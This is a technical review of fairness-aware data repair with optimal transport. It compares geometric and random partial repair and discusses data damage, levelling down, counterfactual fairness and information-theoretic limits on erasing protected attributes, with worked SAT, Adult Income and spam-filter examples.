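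The example is extreme, and del Barrio and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from their general analysis. Their upper bound on the total variation distance after geometric repair does not contain $\lambda$, the amount of repair, and they infer that $\lambda$ does not affect the distance. But the missing $\lambda$ shows only that their argument does not guarantee that more repair reduces the distance. In the SAT example, moving the scores 29 percent of the way lowers the total variation distance from 0.71 to 0.54.

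### Setting a limit on what an observer can learn

Del Barrio and colleagues prove that random repair guarantees a total variation distance of at most $1-\lambda$ between the two groups. This holds because we can pair each member of one group with the member of the other who has the same fully repaired position, and draw the same $B$ for both. With probability $\lambda$ both move to that position and become identical, so a pair can differ with probability at most $1-\lambda$.

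The exact value is lower still when the groups overlap from the start. Each group's new distribution is a mixture of its old distribution and the common one. Subtracting one group's new distribution from the other's cancels the common part, so the new total variation distance is exactly $(1-\lambda)$ times the original. In the two-interval example with repair at one half, random repair reduces the distance from 1 to 0.5, whereas geometric repair leaves it at 1.

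Random repair offers no discount on accuracy, however. For a fixed classifier $g$, the error is a weighted average of the two extremes:

$$\text{error}(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\text{error}(0)+\lambda\,\text{error}(1).$$

A fraction $\lambda$ of the repair therefore adds the same fraction of the error that total repair would add. A guarantee that covers every possible classifier also requires a lot of repair. With the SAT scores, reducing the total variation distance from 0.71 to 0.1 would require $\lambda=0.86$. A distance of 0.1 is the most that guarantees a disparate impact of at least 0.8 when 40 percent of the disadvantaged group succeed.

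A third method builds the limit into the transport plan itself. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, consider organisations that do not know, or may not record, who belongs to which group. They need only the distribution of values in each group of the wider population, and they assume that the data are an unbiased sample of that population. Let $P_i$ be the share of all people with value $i$, let $P_i^0$ and $P_i^1$ be the shares within the two groups, and let $\gamma_{ij}$ be the share of all people whom the plan moves from value $i$ to value $j$. The method looks for a low-cost plan that satisfies

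$$\Big|\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,\frac{P_i^0-P_i^1}{P_i}\Big|\;\le\;\Theta_j \quad\text{for every } j.$$

The left-hand side is the difference between the two groups' shares at the new value $j$. The total variation distance after the repair is therefore at most half the sum of the limits $\Theta_j$. Because the limits add up, small ones can still allow a large distance. Zhou and Mareček suggest limits such as 0.01 or 0.001 to keep the computation stable. With a limit of 0.01 for each value, the guaranteed maximum is 0.5 for 100 possible values and 1 for 200, which guarantees nothing because the distance can never exceed 1.

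Repair that ignores the group can also destroy information about the original score. In the paper's smallest example, one group has one person with a low score and two with a high score, and the other group has the reverse. The repair plan splits the weight at each score equally between two new values. Both groups then have identical distributions, but the new value carries no information about the old score. With only two scores, total repair without group labels always loses all of this information, while a method that used each person's group could preserve some of it.

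### Partial repair on Adult Income

Most users don't need a guarantee that covers every classifier. Del Barrio and colleagues also measured how much repair two particular classifiers needed to reach a disparate impact of 0.8, using the same fixed logistic regression and random forest as in their tests of total repair. The table shows the results, which for random repair are averages over 100 repetitions.

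| Classifier | Partial repair | Amount needed | Error at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.3 | 0.2068 |
| Logistic regression | Geometric | 0.55 | 0.2136 |
| Random forest | Random | 0.5 | 0.1927 |
| Random forest | Geometric | 0.5 | 0.2076 |

"Reached" is used loosely here. The criterion applies to the 95 percent confidence interval for the disparate impact. For the unrepaired classifiers, del Barrio and colleagues quote the upper end of that interval. If they did the same for the repaired ones, the estimated disparate impacts were still below 0.8.

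Random repair led to fewer errors than geometric repair with both classifiers, by about 17 people in 2,500 for logistic regression and 37 for the random forest. In this experiment, partial geometric repair was also less fair and less accurate than total repair. With split records, total repair gave error rates of only 0.2077 and 0.2045, and equal selection rates.

That may reflect the implementation more than geometric repair itself. The random version uses split records. del Barrio and colleagues do not specify how they computed the geometric version, but if it gives each person a single averaged record, it has the higher errors of that procedure. The numbers for logistic regression fit this explanation. The error was 0.2064 without repair and 0.218 after total repair with averaging. The value 55 percent of the way between them is 0.2128, close to the reported 0.2136. The comparison may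 therefore be partly between splitting and averaging. Random repair also has a real advantage with a fixed classifier, because the records it leaves alone look like those the classifier was trained on.

The forest's reported error at $\lambda=0.5$ is also puzzling. The table gives 0.1927, but by the formula for random repair it should be 0.186, midway between 0.168 and 0.2045. The calculation may have counted every copy of a split record as a whole person. Two thirds of the records would then be repaired ones, and the expected error would be about 0.192. If so, the listed amounts for random repair are too low, and its advantage in the amount of repair needed is smaller than it seems.

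Stopping early made almost no difference for logistic regression, where random repair at 0.3 avoided about two of the mistakes that total repair would have caused. For the random forest, it avoided about 30 of 91, so reaching the 0.8 level caused roughly two thirds as many mistakes as equalizing selection rates. Neither reduction is close to the one in the theory, which applies to a different method and a different kind of error.

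At high amounts of repair, geometric repair gave the random forest a higher disparate impact than random repair did. A higher value is not necessarily better, because repair can push it above 1. Total repair with averaged records had produced a disparate impact of 1.1, meaning women had the higher selection rate. Feldman and colleagues also found values above 1 for some partly repaired data and considered them unfair to the majority.

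In their experiments, they retrained the classifier at every 0.1 step in $\lambda$. Repair brought every data set up to a disparate impact of 0.8, and accuracy fell as fairness rose. On Adult Income, total repair lowered utility by two percentage points, so partial repair could recover at most that much. Utility fell much further on German Credit, but that result is less reliable.

### How far apart the groups start

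This example, constructed for this report, separates the effect of the method from the effect of how far apart the groups start. Two groups of equal size each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their means are $+1$ and $-1$ in the first case, and $+5$ and $-5$ in the second. Total repair moves both groups to a bell curve centred on 0.

| Group means | Half repair | Total variation before | Total variation after | Mean squared movement |
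|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | Geometric | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| ±1 | Random | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| ±5 | Geometric | 1.00 | 0.99 | 6.25 |
| ±5 | Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 12.5 |

For the groups that start close together, the two methods protect the attribute about equally well, but random repair causes twice the squared movement. For the groups that start far apart, geometric repair moves everyone by 2.5 standard deviations, yet an observer can still guess the group correctly more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent after random repair.

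A fairer comparison gives both methods the same mean squared movement. Random repair then treats only a quarter of the people. With means at ±1, it leaves a total variation distance of 0.51, which is worse than the 0.38 left by geometric repair. With means at ±5, it leaves 0.75, which is better than geometric repair's 0.99. The two methods leave the same distance when the means are about 4.4 standard deviations apart.

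Few single columns separate two groups as strongly as the pair at ±5, but long records can easily do so. If a record has 100 independent columns and the group means are at ±0.5 in each, the groups are as far apart overall as that pair, even though they overlap heavily in every column. Partial geometric repair is therefore a good compromise for reducing the average gap between groups, and a reasonable one for hiding an attribute that was already hard to read. When the whole record reveals the attribute, a geometric repair that stops halfway takes a quarter of the squared movement of total repair but barely hides the attribute.

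## What else does repair damage, and who bears the harm?

Accuracy is an average over everyone, so it can stay high while repair distorts the data of a small group or makes some people needlessly worse off. Repair can also make an attribute easier to read. These side effects depend on which distribution repair moves the groups to, the size of each group, and what the decision is for.

### Measuring damage to the data

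Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport*, measure how much repair changes each group's distribution. If $f(x)$ is the density of the value $x$ in a group before repair and $f'(x)$ its density afterwards, the data damage is

$$D=\int f(x)\,\log\frac{f(x)}{f'(x)}\,dx.$$

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if repair changes nothing, and it grows as values that used to be common become rare. Giving everybody 475 points would make it infinite, because every other score would disappear. The total damage is the average divergence over the groups, weighted by their size.

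Langbridge and colleagues measure dependence on the protected attribute with the same divergence between the two groups' distributions, averaged over both directions. They report $\hat E$, the dependence after repair divided by the dependence before. $\hat E$ is 0 if repair removes all dependence and above 1 if repair increases it. In the invented SAT example with groups of equal size, total repair reduces the dependence from 3.4 to 0 and causes damage of about 0.6.

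The choice of common distribution affects who bears the damage. Langbridge and colleagues move both groups to the midpoint between them, whatever their sizes, whereas del Barrio and colleagues weight the barycenter by group size. If men made up 80 percent of the test-takers, the formula above would give these results:

| Common distribution | Damage to women's scores | Damage to men's scores | Average |
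|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (mean 475) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Weighted barycenter (mean 430) | 2.38 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The average is nearly the same, but the weighted barycenter damages the minority's data about 15 times as much as the majority's.

Data damage compares distributions and ignores individuals, so it doesn't measure lost information. Shuffling the women's scores at random would cause zero damage, even though we could then learn nothing about a woman from her new score. Converting all scores to a scale from 0 to 1 would count as severe damage, but anyone could convert them back.

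### Less damage, but more dependence

Langbridge and colleagues compared three methods on simulated data with four subgroups of unequal size. The first, which they call geometric repair, moves each point all the way to the midpoint, so it is total repair rather than the partial repair described earlier. The second, distributional repair, comes from their previous paper, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*. It smooths each group's data into a distribution over a fixed grid of values, then moves each person to a grid value drawn at random according to the transport plan. The third, their new method, also moves people partly at random, but first collects enough data on every subgroup.

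| Method | Dependence left, fitted data | Damage, fitted data | Dependence left, new data | Damage, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.02% | 0.394 | – | – |
| Distributional | 1.1% | 0.307 | 1.5% | 0.325 |
| New method | 0.0001% | 0.399 | 0.5% | 0.431 |

(The paper gives the dependence as logarithms. The percentages assume natural logarithms.)

Distributional repair did the least damage, probably because it left more dependence, as Langbridge and colleagues suggest. A rough calculation supports this. For two bell curves with the same spread, moving both a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the midpoint leaves $(1-\lambda)^2$ of the dependence and causes $\lambda^2$ of the full damage. Leaving 1.1 percent of the dependence means moving them 89 percent of the way. Scaling the result for geometric repair to match gives damage of about 0.32, close to the reported 0.307, so removing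 less of the attribute seems to explain most of the difference.

The same calculation predicts damage of about 0.35 for the new method on new data, but the reported figure is 0.431. The prediction is only approximate because the simulated groups are not simple bell curves. Still, the difference may be excess damage from applying a map to people who were not in the sample.

### When repair makes an attribute easier to read

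Langbridge and colleagues also repaired three columns of Adult Income, with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows $\hat E$, the dependence after repair divided by the dependence before.

| Column | Geometric repair | New method, fitted data | New method, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.137 |
| Capital gains | 0.222 | 0.137 | 0.210 |
| Capital losses | 3.106 | 0.564 | 0.302 |

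Geometric repair almost eliminated the dependence of age on sex, but it made capital losses 3.1 times as dependent on sex. The paper does not explain why. One possible cause is the averaging, which del Barrio and colleagues found leaves traces of the attribute.

Suppose two women and three men have no capital losses, and a fourth man has lost \$2,000. Each woman has as much weight as two men. The plan can match one woman with two of the men who lost nothing, and the other woman with the third such man and the man who lost \$2,000. The second woman's matches have an average loss of \$1,000, so her value moves halfway there, to \$500. The value for the man with the loss moves halfway towards her original value of zero, to \$1,000. Only a woman now has a value of \$500 and only a man has a value of \$1,000, so the total variation distance has risen from 0.25 to 0.5. Splitting the second woman's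 record in two, as in del Barrio and colleagues' procedure B, would have reduced it to 0.

The increase on Adult Income may be less serious than it sounds. Langbridge and colleagues left capital gains and losses out of their previous paper because the distributions were already nearly identical for men and women, so tripling a very small dependence may still leave it small. For capital losses, the new method also unexpectedly worked better on new data than on the data used to fit it, which suggests that the estimates for this column are noisy.

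Weekly working hours are a clearer case, because they depended strongly on sex before repair. Geometric repair reduced that dependence by only about a fifth, from 2.70 to 2.13, whereas distributional repair reduced it to 0.53. Many people in Adult Income work exactly 40 hours, so this column also has many tied values.

### Small groups and new arrivals

A transport map is estimated from data, and the estimate is poor for small groups. Suppose an engineer fits the SAT repair to a sample with thousands of men but only 25 women. Women's scores have a standard deviation of 100, so the average of 25 scores is typically about 20 points off. If the sampled women average 570 when the true average is 550, the map lowers women's scores too much, and women outside the sample end up 15 points below men on average. Checking the map on the same sample would not reveal the error, because the map was fitted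 to those women.

Langbridge and colleagues solve this by collecting data on more people in each subgroup until one more person barely changes the estimated distribution. In a simulation with two categories of people, each half men and half women, the repair worked about as well when one category made up 2.5 percent of the population as when it made up half. Without this stopping rule, the repair was worse even when the two categories were almost equal in size.

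This solution can require collecting a lot of data, and it doesn't help if nobody can collect more. Each sex within the small category makes up 1.25 percent of the population, so finding 100 people from one of these subgroups by random sampling takes about 8,000 records. The comparison with the older methods is also somewhat uneven, because all three methods received equally large samples but only the new method's sample had enough people from every subgroup.

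An ordinary transport plan doesn't cover people who arrive after the repair, because it is a table with a row for each person in one group and a column for each person in the other. Distributional repair avoids this problem by using grid values instead of people. It randomly assigns a new score to one of the two nearest grid values, favoring the nearer one, and then moves the score according to the plan for that value.

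In a simulation with 500 people for fitting and 5,000 new people, Langbridge and colleagues found that this left about 1 percent of the dependence in the fitted data and 6 to 7 percent in the new data. On the Adult Income data set, it left 31 percent of the dependence for age in the fitted data and 57 percent in the new data. They suspect that the two parts of the data set differ systematically. If they split the data at random, differences in sample size may be a better explanation, because the divergence is hard to estimate.

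De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, extend the map itself to new points. Their method preserves a property called cyclical monotonicity, which generalises the preservation of rank to records with several columns. If $x_i$ is the original record of person $i$ and $\tilde x_i$ the repaired one, a new record $x$ first receives the repaired record $\tilde x_i$ for which

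$$\langle x,\tilde x_i\rangle-\psi_i$$

is largest. The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The method chooses the constants $\psi_i$ so that everyone in the original sample keeps their own repaired record. This rule makes sudden jumps, because a small change in $x$ can change which person supplies the repaired record. A second step smooths the jumps, so that people with similar records receive similar repairs.

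De-Diego and colleagues tested the method on German Credit, repairing only the amount of credit requested. They trained three types of classifier on repaired data and tested them on new records repaired by interpolation. Disparate impact improved for at least one of the three, and accuracy hardly changed. This is modest evidence, since the other columns could still reveal the protected attribute. The method also assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the original sample. Interpolation gives every new applicant a repaired record, but it cannot correct a map that was wrong because the sample was too small.

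### Keeping differences that seem legitimate

Conditional repair removes group differences only among people who share a trait that the designer considers a legitimate basis for decisions. Langbridge and colleagues use education as this trait. They repair the data of graduates and non-graduates separately, so that male and female graduates have the same distribution, as do male and female non-graduates. This leaves in place any differences that arise because one sex has more graduates.

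Suppose 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women are graduates. After conditional repair, the rest of the record depends on sex only through education. The total variation distance between men and women is therefore at most 0.2, the difference between the two shares. That still allows a large disparity. If graduates have an average score of 600 and non-graduates 400, the average gap between the sexes is 40 points. An employer who hires all graduates and nobody else would hire women at two thirds of the rate for men, which is below the 80 percent threshold.

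In the Adult Income experiment, the allowance was much smaller. About 56 percent of women and 54 percent of men had more than a high school education, so a complete conditional repair could leave a total variation distance of at most 0.03.

Langbridge and colleagues describe the conditional standard as less demanding than removing all dependence, and hence less damaging, which is often but not always true. Two groups can have the same distribution of scores overall but different distributions at each level of education. Conditional repair would then have to move scores that ordinary repair would leave unchanged. Conditional repair also needs more data for reliable maps, because it divides the data into more subgroups.

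Whether education is a legitimate basis for different outcomes depends on the decision. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, conditional repair that treated the high school diploma as legitimate would have preserved the disparity the court objected to.

### Making one group worse off

Even a well-estimated repair can harm people. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise "levelling down", or reducing inequality by making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with the least certain cases. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, which at some point become unacceptable. If a gap remains then, the developers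 can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients and finds no more among Black patients.

Standard fairness methods tend towards such solutions because they require equal rates without specifying how high the rates should be, and they maximise accuracy within that constraint. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the classifier was unsure, and both groups contain uncertain cases. Lowering one group's rate and raising the other's therefore usually loses less accuracy than raising only the lower rate.

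Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on Adult Income with three different fairness measures. Each time, the toolkit improved the worse-off group's rate and reduced the better-off group's. They acknowledge that this does not prove levelling down, since the reduction may have been necessary for the improvement. Developers usually report only the gap between groups, so readers cannot tell who was made worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap while lowering the average detection rate for every group.

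Data repair raises the same concern. In the SAT example, total repair cuts women's pass rate by almost half and raises men's to the same level. If a college has a fixed number of places, men can gain places only if women lose some, so this is not levelling down. But if the score determines who receives a treatment available to everyone who needs it, lowering women's scores denies some of them treatment without helping any man. Moving only the men's scores to match the women's distribution would avoid this, though it raises the upper limit on the accuracy loss.

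Some philosophers think equality is valuable in itself. On that view, abolishing public housing to end unequal access to it would be an improvement in at least one respect, even though tenants would lose their homes. Most egalitarians also care about people's welfare, so they can reject such a policy overall. Mittelstadt and colleagues reject levelling down in most uses of machine learning, but they describe two purposes that might justify it.

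One reason to make the better-off group worse off is to remove an entrenched advantage. Most colleges could not afford to fund every sport as generously as prestigious men's teams, so equal funding may require cutting the men's budgets. The other reason is to protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Similarly, developers could deliberately worsen a model's performance for the majority so that a company has a reason to fix it for everyone before using it.

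Equal treatment can also express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure. Benton County and Jackson both withdrew a benefit from everyone, but Benton County did so to extend it later, while Jackson did so to avoid sharing it. Fairness software cannot distinguish between these motives, so the people who use it have to justify the loss.

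As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group. On Adult Income, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to match men's without lowering men's. This reduced accuracy more than the usual method did, and they showed the result only on training data. A minimum rate helps only if a positive decision benefits the person, and a loan that someone cannot repay may leave them worse off than a refusal.

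### Individuals and subgroups

Equal selection rates do not guarantee that a rule treats any particular person fairly. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, consider what a person's record would have been if the person had belonged to the other group. Changing only the entry for sex can produce an unrealistic record, such as that of a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. De Lara and colleagues instead use a transport map $T$ to find each person's counterpart in the other group. For a single score, the counterpart of a man is the woman with the same rank. A decision rule $h$ is then fair to individuals if

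$$h(x,s)=h(T(x),s'),$$

where $s$ is the person's group and $s'$ the other group.

A rule that meets this standard also selects both groups at the same rate, because the men's counterparts together make up the women's distribution. But a rule can select both groups at the same rate without meeting the standard. An employer who hired the top half of women and the bottom half of men would have equal hiring rates, while rejecting the best man and hiring his counterpart.

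After total repair with the same map, any rule that uses only the repaired data meets the standard, because counterparts end up at the same point. Partial repair does not guarantee this. In the SAT example, a man with 500 points and a woman with 750 are counterparts, but geometric repair at one half gives him 562.5 and her 687.5. If random repair at one half draws separately for each person, it moves one of them and leaves the other unchanged in half of all cases. Random repair therefore creates arbitrary differences between individuals, although it protects better against guessing the group.

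The standard is reliable only if the pairing is sound. De Lara and colleagues prove that every classifier with equal selection rates is fair to individuals under some pairing. The employer in the example could pair the women it hired with the men it hired, and the women it rejected with the men it rejected. De Lara and colleagues warn that companies could use this to make a discriminatory rule look fair, and argue that anyone who chooses a pairing should have to justify it.

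One possible justification for the pairing is that it shows what a change of sex would have caused. The optimal transport map does this if the effects are linear, so that sex shifts each column by a fixed amount, and if sex shares no causes with the other columns. The map can fail if the effect varies from person to person. In one of De Lara and colleagues' examples, the attribute changes one column by an amount that depends on the square of another, and the optimal map pairs people differently than the true causal model does.

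Even a good pairing of men and women leaves subgroups unprotected. Suppose half of the women and half of the men are over 50, the older women have the lowest scores among women, and the older men's scores are spread evenly among men. Total repair by sex preserves everyone's rank within their sex. If an employer then hires the top half, it hires half of the men and half of the women, including half of the older men but none of the older women.

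Treating each combination of attributes as a separate group, as Feldman and colleagues did with sex and race, would solve this if there were enough data. But ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations. Even if the 48,842 people in Adult Income were spread evenly among them, each group would have only about 48 members. If scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, each group's average score would typically be off by about 14 points.

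## How much must be lost whenever an attribute is removed?

To tell whether a better method could have avoided the losses measured so far, we need a lower limit on the loss from any method. The bound for transport repair by del Barrio and colleagues is an upper limit, so we can't use it for this.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, plot every possible representation as a point, according to how much it reveals about the task and how much about the attribute. The ideal representation would reveal everything about the task and nothing about the attribute, but it is generally impossible to achieve if the two are related. The gap between the ideal point and the best achievable one is unavoidable loss, and any further shortfall of a particular method is excess damage.

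### Counting information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about something before we see it. If $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among 1,024 equally likely words has ten. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has only 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result.

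The conditional entropy $H(X|A)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once we know $A$. The mutual information $I(X;A)=H(X)-H(X|A)$ is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when $X$ and $A$ are independent. A changed representation $Z$ is therefore totally repaired, meaning it has the same distribution in every group, when $I(Z;A)=0$.

### The most that can survive

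*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit on how much of a representation $X$ can survive in $Z$ if $Z$ contains no trace of the attribute $A$. The derivation splits the information that $Z$ gives about $X$ and $A$ together in two ways:

$$I(Z;X)+I(Z;A|X)=I(Z;A)+I(Z;X|A).$$

The second term on the left is what $Z$ reveals about the attribute to someone who already knows $X$. It is zero, because the method computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, perhaps with some random numbers. The first term on the right is zero because the erasure is complete. That leaves

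$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;X|A)\le H(X|A),$$

so every method must lose at least $H(X)-H(X|A)$, which is $I(X;A)$. A method that also uses the group label, as most fairness repair does, cannot beat this limit. The second term on the left may then be positive, which only leaves less for $I(Z;X)$.

The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that they outnumber the groups, and that no representation occurs in more than one group. Its example is removing gender from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. English has finitely many words, and each has a single embedding. The derivation needs only the first assumption, which keeps the entropies finite. But if no representation occurs in more than one group, the representation always identifies the attribute, so the minimum loss is the attribute's entropy, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no attribute.

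A small example in the paper reaches the limit. The representations $x_1$ and $x_2$ occur only in one group, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ only in the other. The method maps $x_1$ and $x_3$ to one new point, and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to another. If all four are equally likely, the original representation contains two bits of information and the new one contains one.

This works because the two groups have the same distribution apart from the names of the points. The paper concludes that the limit cannot be reached for groups without this property, but this holds only for methods that use no randomness. A proof in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (Coban, Shkel and Telatar, 2026) contains a construction that reaches the limit for any two disjoint groups. It pairs each representation with a random one from the other group and always lists the first group's member first. Pairs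 built from either group then have the same distribution, so a pair does not reveal which member is the original. Anyone who later learned the group could recover the original exactly, so only the information about the group is lost.

The construction also shows that the information that survives can be of little use. Suppose an employer received each woman's application paired with a random man's, and each man's with a random woman's. The employer would have nearly all the information in the original files but would not know which of the two applications to judge.

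### Incomplete erasure

If a method keeps $u$ bits about $X$, let $\epsilon(u)$ be the smallest amount of information about the attribute that must remain. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* takes two limits on this amount from Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*:

$$\max\{0,\;u-H(X|A)\}\;\le\;\epsilon(u)\;\le\;u\,\frac{I(A;X)}{H(X)}.$$

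On a graph the two limits enclose a funnel. In the example with four representations, keeping 1.5 of the two bits leaves at least 0.5 bits about the attribute, and need not leave more than 0.75. A simple method achieves the upper figure. It passes on the whole representation three quarters of the time and a blank the rest of the time. (The paper at one point treats the upper limit as the minimum itself, but that holds only for some distributions.)

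For disjoint groups, a method can reach the lower limit exactly by choosing at random between the original representation and the best complete erasure. Each bit kept about the representation beyond $H(X|A)$ then reveals one bit about the attribute. Partial erasure therefore loses one bit about the representation for each bit it removes about the attribute, whereas Chzhen and Schreuder found that partial repair of predictions has a less than proportional loss, measured in squared distances.

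### An experiment with text embeddings

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also introduces an erasure method and tests it on artificial data for which the limit is known. The method reached the limit when the groups had matching distributions, but not otherwise.

A second test used embeddings from text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns a text into 3,072 numbers. The paper calls these GPT-4 representations, but they don't come from GPT-4's inner layers. The test removed information about religion from the embeddings of online comments, then used the edited embeddings to predict how toxic the comments were. The new method left less information about religion than five existing methods did, and the toxicity predictions became fairer with little increase in error.

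This test cannot show whether the method came close to the limit, because entropy is very hard to estimate for such long lists. The paper instead measured how well a neural network could reconstruct the original embeddings. It also used a classifier to estimate how much information about religion remained, and a stronger classifier might find more.

### When the task needs the missing bit

An embedding of 3,072 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 49,152 bits. Losing even one bit can do harm, because the task may depend on it.

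Consider an example constructed for this report. Half of the messages that reach an email filter mention money. Of these, 90 percent are spam, compared with 10 percent of the others. An engineer erases every trace of whether a message mentions money. Half of all messages are spam, so the correct answer $Y$ has an entropy of one bit. The derivation above also works with $Y$ in place of $X$, and it gives

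$$I(Z;Y)\le H(Y|A)=0.47.$$

At most 0.47 of the task's one bit can survive, however much else the representation contains.

The true maximum is lower still. Coban and colleagues prove that, for an attribute with two values, the most that can survive is exactly

$$H(Y)-d_{TV}\,H(A),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of $Y$. In the example this distance is 0.8, so only 0.2 bits can survive. The following erased representation achieves this by giving some messages a mark and leaving the rest blank. The table shows 100 messages of each kind.

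| Message | Marked "spam" | Marked "legitimate" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions money | 10 spam | 10 legitimate | 80 spam |
| Does not mention money | 10 spam | 10 legitimate | 80 legitimate |

Each mark is equally common in both rows, so it gives no information about money. The mark determines the answer for 20 percent of the messages, and for the rest, both answers are equally likely.

To see why no representation does better, suppose that $Z$ and the group together determine the answer. For some values of $Z$, the answer is the same in both groups, so $Z$ alone determines it. For the others, the answer depends on the group, and because $Z$ is independent of the group, the full uncertainty $H(A)$ remains. These other values occur with probability at least $d_{TV}$, because the two groups' answer distributions differ by that much.

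### Errors in the two groups

Bits do not translate directly into mistakes. For those there is a theorem by Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the base rates, the shares of positive outcomes in the two groups. If a classifier uses a representation that contains no trace of the group, its error rates satisfy

$$\text{Err}_0+\text{Err}_1\ge|p_0-p_1|.$$

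The proof is short. Such a classifier predicts a positive outcome equally often in both groups. In each group, the share of positive predictions differs from the share of actual positives by at most the error rate. The two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference between their shares of actual positives.

For the email filter, the two error rates must add up to at least 80 percentage points, so at least one kind of message has an error rate of 40 percent or more. The marks in the table reach this limit too. Tossing a coin for each blank message gives an error rate of 40 percent for both kinds. Treating every blank message as spam gives an error rate of zero for messages about money and 80 percent for the others.

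The limit does not depend on the size of the groups. Suppose 1 percent of messages mentioned money and the filter let every blank message through. Its overall error rate would be 0.8 percent, but it would miss eight out of nine spam messages about money.

If some trace of the attribute remains, the minimum sum of the filter's error rates falls by the total variation distance between the groups' representations. With a remaining distance of 0.3, that minimum falls to 50 percentage points.

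Zhao and Gordon also trained neural networks to predict income on the Adult Income data, where 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women had high incomes. They trained a second network to predict each person's sex from the first network's last hidden layer, and rewarded the first network for making this difficult. The table compares three weights on that reward.

| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Sum of men's and women's error rates | Gap in selection rates |
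|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

The theorem requires the error rates to add up to at least 0.197 after complete removal. The ordinary network's total already exceeded that, so the theorem does not require any extra error here. It sets a minimum for the total error rather than for the increase, and imperfect classifiers may already make enough mistakes to meet it.

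A weight of 5 closed most of the gap in selection rates and added 0.9 percentage points of overall error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points but hardly narrowed the gap further. Much of that additional error looks like excess damage, although the stronger training may also have removed traces of sex that this classifier did not use.

### Matching the groups within each outcome

Matching the groups only within each outcome class avoids the theorem's lower limit, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) shows. In the email example, spam about money would look like other spam, and legitimate messages about money like other legitimate ones. A perfect filter meets this standard, but the attribute is not hidden, because anyone who sees the filter's verdict can guess whether the message mentions money and be right 90 percent of the time.

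Is it possible to match the groups both overall and within each outcome class? Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when base rates differ, a representation that does both carries no information about the outcome. Let $\mu_1$ be the distribution of the representation for positive outcomes and $\mu_0$ for negative ones. By assumption, each is the same in both groups. Group $g$ as a whole then has the distribution $p_g\mu_1+(1-p_g)\mu_0$. If the two groups also match overall, subtracting one group's distribution from the other's gives

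$$(p_0-p_1)(\mu_1-\mu_0)=0.$$

Since the base rates differ, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ must be equal. Spam and legitimate messages would then look exactly alike, and even the 0.2 bits in the earlier table would be lost.

Matsui Smola and Smola's conclusion that this "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed" is too broad, because many methods attempt only one kind of matching. Total repair, for example, matches the groups only overall, and the classifier that Feldman and colleagues trained on repaired Adult Income data still did much better than coin tosses.

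The paper also describes what is possible when the matching is only approximate. For a yes-or-no decision, let $\varepsilon$ be the gap between the groups' selection rates. Let $\rho$ be the gap between their true positive rates or between their false positive rates, whichever is larger. The signal $s_g$ is the difference between the true and false positive rates in group $g$, ignoring its sign. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. Then

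$$s_g\le\frac{\varepsilon+\rho}{|p_0-p_1|}.$$

If the email filter's two gaps can add up to at most 0.1, its signal can be at most 0.125. The base rates in Adult Income are much closer together, so the same limit on the gaps allows a signal of up to about 0.5.

Some methods reach this limit, up to a point that depends on the data. One starts with a representation that matches across groups within each outcome class and replaces it with a constant for a random fraction of people. The signal and the gap in selection rates then shrink in the same proportion, so, as with random repair, closing half the gap loses half as much signal as closing all of it.

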